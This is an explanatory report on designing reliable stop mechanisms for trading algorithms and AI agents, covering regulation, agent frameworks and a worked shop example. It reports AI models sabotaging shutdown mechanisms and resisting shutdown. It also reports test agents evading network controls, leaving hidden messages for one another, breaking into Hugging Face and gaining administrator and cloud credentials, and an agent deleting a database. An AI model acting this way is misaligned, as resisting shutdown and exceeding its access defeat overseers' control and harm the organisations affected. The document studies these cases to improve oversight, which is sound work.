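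### The British review of ten firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, examined how ten firms that trade with their own money applied RTS 6. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested more data and met the firms. Self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market.

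The weaknesses were mostly in testing and paperwork. Some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and some tested their algorithms without a written procedure. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, much as the Tokyo exchange relied on Fujitsu and Fujitsu on its supplier. Some policies were out of date. A few self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including the rules on outsourced technology and on training compliance staff.

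Some firms also hadn't recorded who was responsible for the controls that block orders or for those that check trades afterwards, and some compliance staff didn't understand these controls well. Some lists of algorithms didn't specify who was approved to operate them. Unclear ownership lengthens the second step of the stop path during a fault, because people first have to find out who may decide.

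The published findings do not mention kill functions, so they do not show whether any of the ten firms could cancel all its orders at once, or had tried. The FCA may have covered this in its data request or in its feedback to each firm. But the public part of the review, like Knight's own compliance reviews, deals much more with documents and procedures than with demonstrations that controls work.

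The follow-up was modest. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request that September, confirms that the regulator had obtained attestations, or formal assurances, from two of the firms and had sent no further data requests since the review. *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a commentary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, advises trading firms to run and document kill-switch drills within about 90 days. This is the law firm's own advice, and the FCA stressed that its review created no new requirements.

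### A "stop" button for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act has a similar duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, either because of what people use them for or because they are part of a regulated product. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build in the means of oversight, specify measures for the customer to take, or both.

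The table compares the two sets of rules along the stop path.

| Step | RTS 6, for trading firms | Article 14, for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Alerts within five seconds | People can monitor the system and notice anomalies |
| Decide | Compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the kill function | People can decide not to use the system, and know the risk of trusting it too much |
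| Get the command through | Immediate cancellation at any or all exchanges | "Stop" button or similar procedure |
| Halt | Shutdown without disorderly trading | Halt in a safe state |
| Settle | Plan for remaining orders and positions | People can override or reverse the output |
| Regular test of the stop | Yearly | None specified in this article |

Article 14 covers every step but gives no numbers. It applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which is hard to avoid in a rule for systems as different as exam graders and medical devices. A safe state for one system may be dangerous for another. In its guide to the article, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of a smart insulin pump. Stopping the pump prevents an overdose, but a patient who goes too long without insulin is also in danger.

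Other parts of the Act may lead to regular tests of the stop. Suppliers must monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans by September 2027, and the template could easily include a trial of the stop. Technical standards could also set out the details, and AESIA's guide refers to a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

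The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, partly because the European Union amended the Act in summer 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. AI in machinery will instead come under the Machinery Regulation, which already has detailed rules on emergency stops. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI to that regulation by August 2028.

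Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a supplier has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to avoid a redesign, even one that would improve the stop. The explanation in the amending law does not address whether a long series of small updates counts as a significant change.

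Most of the AI agents that people have struggled to stop would probably fall outside Article 14, because sorting e-mail and writing code are not in themselves high-risk uses under the Act. An agent that decided who receives a public benefit would be covered.

### Voluntary advice for AI agents

Advice written for agents covers more of them, but it is voluntary. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has published a risk-management profile for AI agents that extends a framework from the US standards agency NIST. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical commentary, summarises the profile's advice on stopping. The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to prevent the agent from bypassing either. It cites tests in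 which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, which is a good reason to put the mechanism where the agent's tools can't reach it.

The profile also recommends checkpoints, where a person reviews the agent's work after it has run unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software. The commentary objects that by then the agent has already made the important decisions, and that a person should approve sensitive actions beforehand. If a checkpoint comes every 100 calls, a fault that begins at a random point will run for about 50 calls on average before anyone sees it. That may be acceptable for an agent that drafts reports, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single call. Checkpoints are still useful, because an agent that has to wait for review can't keep acting on a mistake all night.

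The commentary's other main objection is that the profile treats shutdown as if there were only one agent. An agent may have started others and given them credentials, and as the commentary puts it, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." Bengio and colleagues raised the same problem about retiring agents. Stanford Law School instead proposes several layers of controls, including a kill switch that records the agent's state, a way to quarantine the agent and reverse its changes, and limits on how often it can act and how much it can spend. These come from a catalogue of 48 controls that the commentary also promotes.

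The limits are probably the most useful of these layers, since they reduce the damage even if the kill switch fails. But each layer is another standby device that can break without anyone noticing. The commentary describes its controls as auditable, yet proposes no schedule for testing them. A company could install all the layers, pass an audit of its documents, and discover only during an emergency that the quarantine depends on a login the agent has just disabled.

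## Keeping an AI agent stoppable

Suppose the online shop from the refund example now has 40 AI agents that answer customers' e-mail and update the order database. They share one login for e-mail and another for the database, run scheduled jobs overnight and can start helper agents. Each takes two actions a second. The European duty to provide a stop button would probably not cover them, so the shop has to work out for itself what it needs to be able to stop them.

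If stopping takes 220 seconds from fault to rest, and every action in that time is wrong, the fault produces

40 × 2 × 220 = 17,600 actions.

Limiting each agent to 0.1 actions a second cuts this to 880. The table uses invented figures to show how much of the time each of the five steps in the stop path takes.

| Step | Time | Actions at 2 a second | Actions at 0.1 a second | What the shop needs |
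|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 s | 4,800 | 240 | Automatic triggers |
| Decide | 90 s | 7,200 | 360 | A named person with authority to stop the agents |
| Get the command through | 20 s | 1,600 | 80 | A route outside the agents and their chat |
| Halt | 20 s | 1,600 | 80 | Credentials it can revoke |
| Settle | 30 s | 2,400 | 120 | A list of everything the agents started, and a way to cancel queued actions |
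| Total | 220 s | 17,600 | 880 | |

Some security agencies would advise against this deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access.

### Triggers, and someone who may stop the agents

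Nobody can read 80 actions a second, so automatic triggers have to detect most faults. Simple triggers count events, such as deletions per minute or new helper agents, and pause the agents when a count passes its limit. The Chicago futures exchange's pause worked this way, and Knight had nothing similar for its router. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatic alerts and pauses for unusual agent behaviour. Nobody knows how many agent faults such counts would catch. A limit on deletions might have stopped the agent in Yue's inbox early, but it would miss an agent that sends wrong answers at the normal rate.

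A second model can look for subtler faults, but the results so far are mixed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were deliberate sabotage, which is probably harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

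OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a more favourable result. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a new incident would be a fairer test.

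Knight's staff had no rule for when to disconnect the router, so the shop should name one person on each shift, and a deputy, who may stop all 40 agents without asking anyone. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which seems right, although OpenAI has not published results for the rule.

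Thirty minutes is too long for the shop, because its agents would take 144,000 actions in that time. Pausing them automatically and having a person review the pause afterwards would remove the 90 seconds of deciding, which would cut the number of actions from 17,600 to 10,400. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes keeping a person accountable for such decisions by having them define in advance which actions a machine may take at full speed. All of these actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The paper discusses security measures such as isolating a computer, but pausing an agent usually meets the same condition. OpenAI is also working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

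### A command route outside the chat

OpenClaw's typed stop messages and Replit's verbal freeze both depended on the model to obey them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence for putting the stop outside the model. It tested the stop controls in six widely used frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. None reliably blocked every action after someone paused, rejected or cancelled a task, or after the task timed out.

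The most serious fault occurs when an agent requests two actions at once, for example a refund that needs approval and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the e-mail, so the customer has already been promised the money if the supervisor then rejects the refund. All five frameworks that could hold an action for approval had this fault. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of them, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause went ahead, and none of the 331 scheduled for later steps did. Similarly, some actions took effect after the framework had reported the task as cancelled.

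The fault appears only when a model requests several actions together. It occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks written to allow such requests. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models changed records one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

Khan repaired the frameworks with a gate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. The gate held all the actions that had bypassed the earlier controls. It added about a millisecond to each change and could admit about 12,000 actions a second, far more than the shop's 80. But the gate works only if agents can't bypass it. An agent that can write code and has the database password could connect to the database directly, so the shop has to keep the password at the gate and block every other network route.

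Some models have resisted being shut down in tests, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists prioritizing the task as one of the reasons they gave. The mechanism for stopping an agent therefore must not rely on the model's cooperation.

The gate's controls must also keep working when the shop's e-mail, database or normal login fails, just as Tokyo's halts should have worked without the shared disk. With agents, the fault that makes a stop necessary may also cause such an outage. Before the Hugging Face break-in, heavy agent activity had overloaded a shared software service at OpenAI and taken it down. If the shop's stop route used the same login server as its agents, a runaway fleet could block that route just by keeping the server busy.

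### Credentials the shop can revoke

Shared credentials make it hard to stop just one agent. If agent 17 goes wrong, the shop can revoke the e-mail login for all 40 agents or for none, and staff may hesitate to stop the 39 that are working properly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, and a register that staff regularly compare with the agents running. Anything missing from the register gets no access. The shop also has to know what each credential permits, as the PocketOS case shows.

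Revoking access may not take effect immediately. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes a kill switch for agents that an administrator operates by disabling three separate components. The agent then can't obtain new access tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes those too. If the shop's tokens last 15 minutes and expire at random moments, they have seven and a half minutes left on average. An administrator who forgot the last step would allow

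80 × 450 = 36,000

further actions, more than twice the table's total. With one-minute tokens the figure is 2,400, but then the agents also halt within a minute whenever the server that issues tokens breaks down.

Helper agents complicate this further. In the scheme proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including helpers' credentials. But a helper may work for both the e-mail agents and the warehouse. *VERA* (2026) points out that cancelling everything below an agent would wrongly stop such a helper, while cancelling only what one organisation deployed could miss helpers elsewhere. Its method stops only the agents that have no other valid authorisation. In an emergency, though, the shop may reasonably stop too much and restore the warehouse's access afterwards.

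Suspending an agent should also be separate from deleting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates them so that audit records survive. The agent must still be deleted eventually, because it may keep its registration and trusted connections after its access is revoked. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a dormant threat.

### Agents that find another way in

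Unlike Knight's router, which could not write a second router or look for another route to the exchange, an AI agent can start new processes, write code and change its own environment. An operator therefore cannot assume that closing one route will keep it stopped.

This happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had exploited weaknesses in the shared software service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. After that service failed, staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Staff then restarted the tests. On 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete, agents regained internet access by another method and started a new message board. No security alert flagged the activity until 19 July.

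This was an extreme case. The models were working on very hard hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that its normal product settings could make such behaviour over 100 times less common. But it shows that revoking credentials is not enough while the agents' processes are still running or can be started again. The shop would also have to end those processes, and find out how the agents got in before restarting them.

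### Everything the agents have started

When an agent stops, its scheduled jobs and helpers may keep running, much as systemd restarts a program after an engineer kills it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a coordinated shutdown for agents under test that would also work for the shop. The surrounding software, not the agent, records each helper, program and schedule the agent starts. On shutdown, a controller uses this list to cancel running and queued work, disable schedules, revoke access, and remove saved instructions that could restart anything. A separate program then checks what is still running.

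The order can matter because an agent may have set up a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Ending the agent would then trigger the task, so Lu would disable that task first. If the shop first blocks all actions at the gate, staff can go through the list in the right order without further harm to customers. This combination of the two designs is an inference, and nobody has tested it in a deployment like the shop's.

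*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how an operator can wrongly conclude that everything has stopped. In one example, an agent reserves something with an outside supplier and puts a message in a queue to complete the order. The operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three signs are accurate, but the message is already in the queue, so another program can still complete the order.

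The proposed remedy is for each outside service to refuse any action under the old authorisation. In a small set of simulated tests, late actions got through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority centrally, but failed when the service itself also refused them. The method reports, in effect, "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", and it never treats a lack of response as "stopped". Many of the shop's suppliers probably do not offer this kind of refusal, so staff would get "cannot tell" for those suppliers and would have to telephone them.

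Staff also have to deal with actions that have already taken effect. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each action and pairs it with one that offsets it, such as cancelling an order. If it finds no offsetting action, it treats the original action as having nothing to undo, which would be wrong for a sent e-mail. The result of some actions may also be unknown because the service's reply never arrived. Repeating such an action can make it take effect twice, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), so staff should first check with the service whether it went through.

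*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public descriptions of agents and related research. Only two clearly described recovery or rollback, and 38 partly described it. The systems may have controls that the descriptions omit.

### When a cap or a delay beats a faster button

The cap of 0.1 actions a second reduces the harm twentyfold. To get the same reduction from a faster stop, the shop would have to cut the whole path from 220 seconds to 11, which would leave no time for a person to decide.

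A cap on all actions would make the agents very slow, so the shop would do better to cap only those that change something, such as sending e-mail and editing records. If one action in 20 changes something, the agents already average 0.1 of these a second, and the cap would limit bursts but not wrong changes made at the usual rate.

The cap also has to cover the agents as a group. Suppose each of the 40 starts nine helpers, and every helper gets its own allowance. The fault then produces

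400 × 0.1 × 220 = 8,800 actions,

ten times as many as the shop planned for. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, found a similar effect in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each kept within its own limits, but when a price alert prompted many to buy at once, the group exceeded the company's total risk limit by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents the factor was 48.

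Mohammadi also compared a circuit breaker, which halted all the agents once losses reached a limit, with a shared budget, which was charged before each purchase. With the circuit breaker, losses ended at 2.2 times the limit when they were observed with a delay and 1.03 times when they were observed instantly. The budget kept losses at about 0.48 times the limit. A faster stop therefore helped a great deal, but checking the total before each purchase helped more. However, the budget lost business because it allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases that the agents requested during the rush. The result also depends on correctly estimating how much each purchase puts at risk, which may be difficult outside a simulation.

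A delay may be better still for actions that nobody can undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats an irreversible action as instantaneous, so monitoring cannot interrupt it. The single command that lost PocketOS its database fits this description. The paper concludes that operators need a delay, a confirmation or a commitment in stages.

About 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible. The table applies that share to the shop's 17,600 actions and compares several measures, each used alone.

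| Measure | Irreversible actions that take effect |
|---|---|
| None | 141 |
| Stop twice as fast (110 s) | 70 |
| Hold irreversible actions for one minute | 102 |
| Cap of 0.1 actions a second for each agent | 7 |
| Hold irreversible actions for five minutes | 0 |

The five-minute hold works because it lasts longer than the stop path takes, so every wrong action is still waiting when staff cancel the queue. With the one-minute hold, they can cancel only actions requested in the last minute. Both figures assume that the triggers examine requests. If the shop learns of a fault only when customers complain, the hold delays the harm and the complaint equally, so it prevents nothing. A delay is also no use for urgent actions, such as blocking a stolen card.

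### Drills, new tools and hidden dependencies

A useful drill starts with a planted fault, such as an agent deleting dummy records, and ends when a separate check shows that nothing is still running. Staff record the time for each step and compare it with the planned 220 seconds. Afterwards, a second person confirms that the triggers are back on, because a drill could otherwise leave them off, as testing did at Buncefield.

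Monthly drills of 15 minutes would stop the agents for three hours a year. If four people spend an hour on each, the shop also pays for 48 hours of work. By the earlier estimate for a program with 50 changes a year, testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the average chance of a broken stop from 21 per cent to 2 per cent. That seems worth the time for agents that can change the order database, but a business with one agent that drafts text could reasonably test less often. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing incident response but sets no interval. None of the research on agents has compared intervals, so the case for monthly drills rests on this arithmetic and on experience with industrial equipment.

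Every new tool needs its own stop test. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked until engineers used it on a kind of rule they had never switched off before. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's description changes or the agent can delegate to a new helper, because the agent can then do more even if nobody has changed its code. As part of that approval, the shop can start an action with the new tool, stop the agent halfway and check the result. Khan's findings support testing each tool, because whether cancelling worked depended on technical details of how each one ran. The worst fault appeared only when an agent requested two actions at once, so the shop should also test tools in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, which an automatic test can cover.

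To find hidden dependencies, staff should disconnect one service at a time during a drill and try to stop the agents without it. Tokyo and Facebook had controls that would have failed this test. For the shop, the services to disconnect include the chat program, the company login, the database and the AI provider's website.

### Making it cheap to stop

Automatic triggers will sometimes stop healthy agents. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a false stop costs. Let C be that cost, H the harm prevented by stopping at once instead of waiting for a person to decide, and p the chance that the alarm is real. Stopping at once is worthwhile if

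p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

At the shop, a person takes 90 seconds to decide, during which the agents take 7,200 actions. If each action costs $2 to put right, H is $14,400. When agents lose their unfinished work and a false stop costs $2,000, an alarm must have at least a 12 per cent chance of being real to justify a stop. If they can resume where they left off and a false stop costs $200, a 1.4 per cent chance is enough. Saving the agents' state therefore lets the shop set its triggers to go off much earlier and gives staff less reason to hesitate.

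Saving the agent's conversation is not enough, because files and programs may have changed since. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together. But it cannot restore the outside world, which makes resuming risky. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500, crashes and restarts from a point before the payment. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. In the paper's experiment with simulated services, all ten restarts repeated an action. Users or developers had also reported related problems in 12 frameworks.

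Tokyo's exchange had the same difficulty after its halt because it had no safe way to reconcile its records with brokers' records. The shop should keep its log of completed outside actions separate from the saved state, so that restoring an agent doesn't erase it, and check the log before allowing any action again. Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model to recognise repeated actions that differ only in details such as the reference number, but they had not yet built it.

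### Halting midway, and misuse of the switch

Stopping a system can do harm, as pilots of the 737 MAX found when they cut power to the motor they needed. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the concern that ending an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause large losses. The shop can avoid much of this harm by choosing a safe state for each kind of work. The gate could either let a database change finish or reverse it completely, refuse all new changes, and pass customers to human staff. If the agents ran something that cannot pause, such as the cooling in a warehouse of frozen food, a replacement would have to take over first, as Lu advises.

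Staff can also restrict an agent without stopping it, for example by letting it read records but not change them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a kill switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. Smaller stops do less damage when the alarm is false, but choosing among them takes time, as it did at Knight. If the source of the problem isn't obvious, the shop's safest rule is probably to stop everything first and then release the healthy agents.

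An attacker could also use a kill switch to shut down the shop's customer service on its busiest day. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The gate should therefore accept only commands with a digital signature, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for agents' instructions generally.

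Stricter checks slow down genuine stops, so the shop should reserve them for the commands that could do the most harm. One authorised person should be able to pause the agents, because a mistaken or malicious pause is easy to reverse. Deleting agents, changing the triggers and restarting after an emergency can require two people. An attacker who steals one person's key could then interrupt the service repeatedly but not destroy anything. The keys must also be stored where the agents cannot reach them. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a computing cluster and, through it, access to stored cloud credentials.
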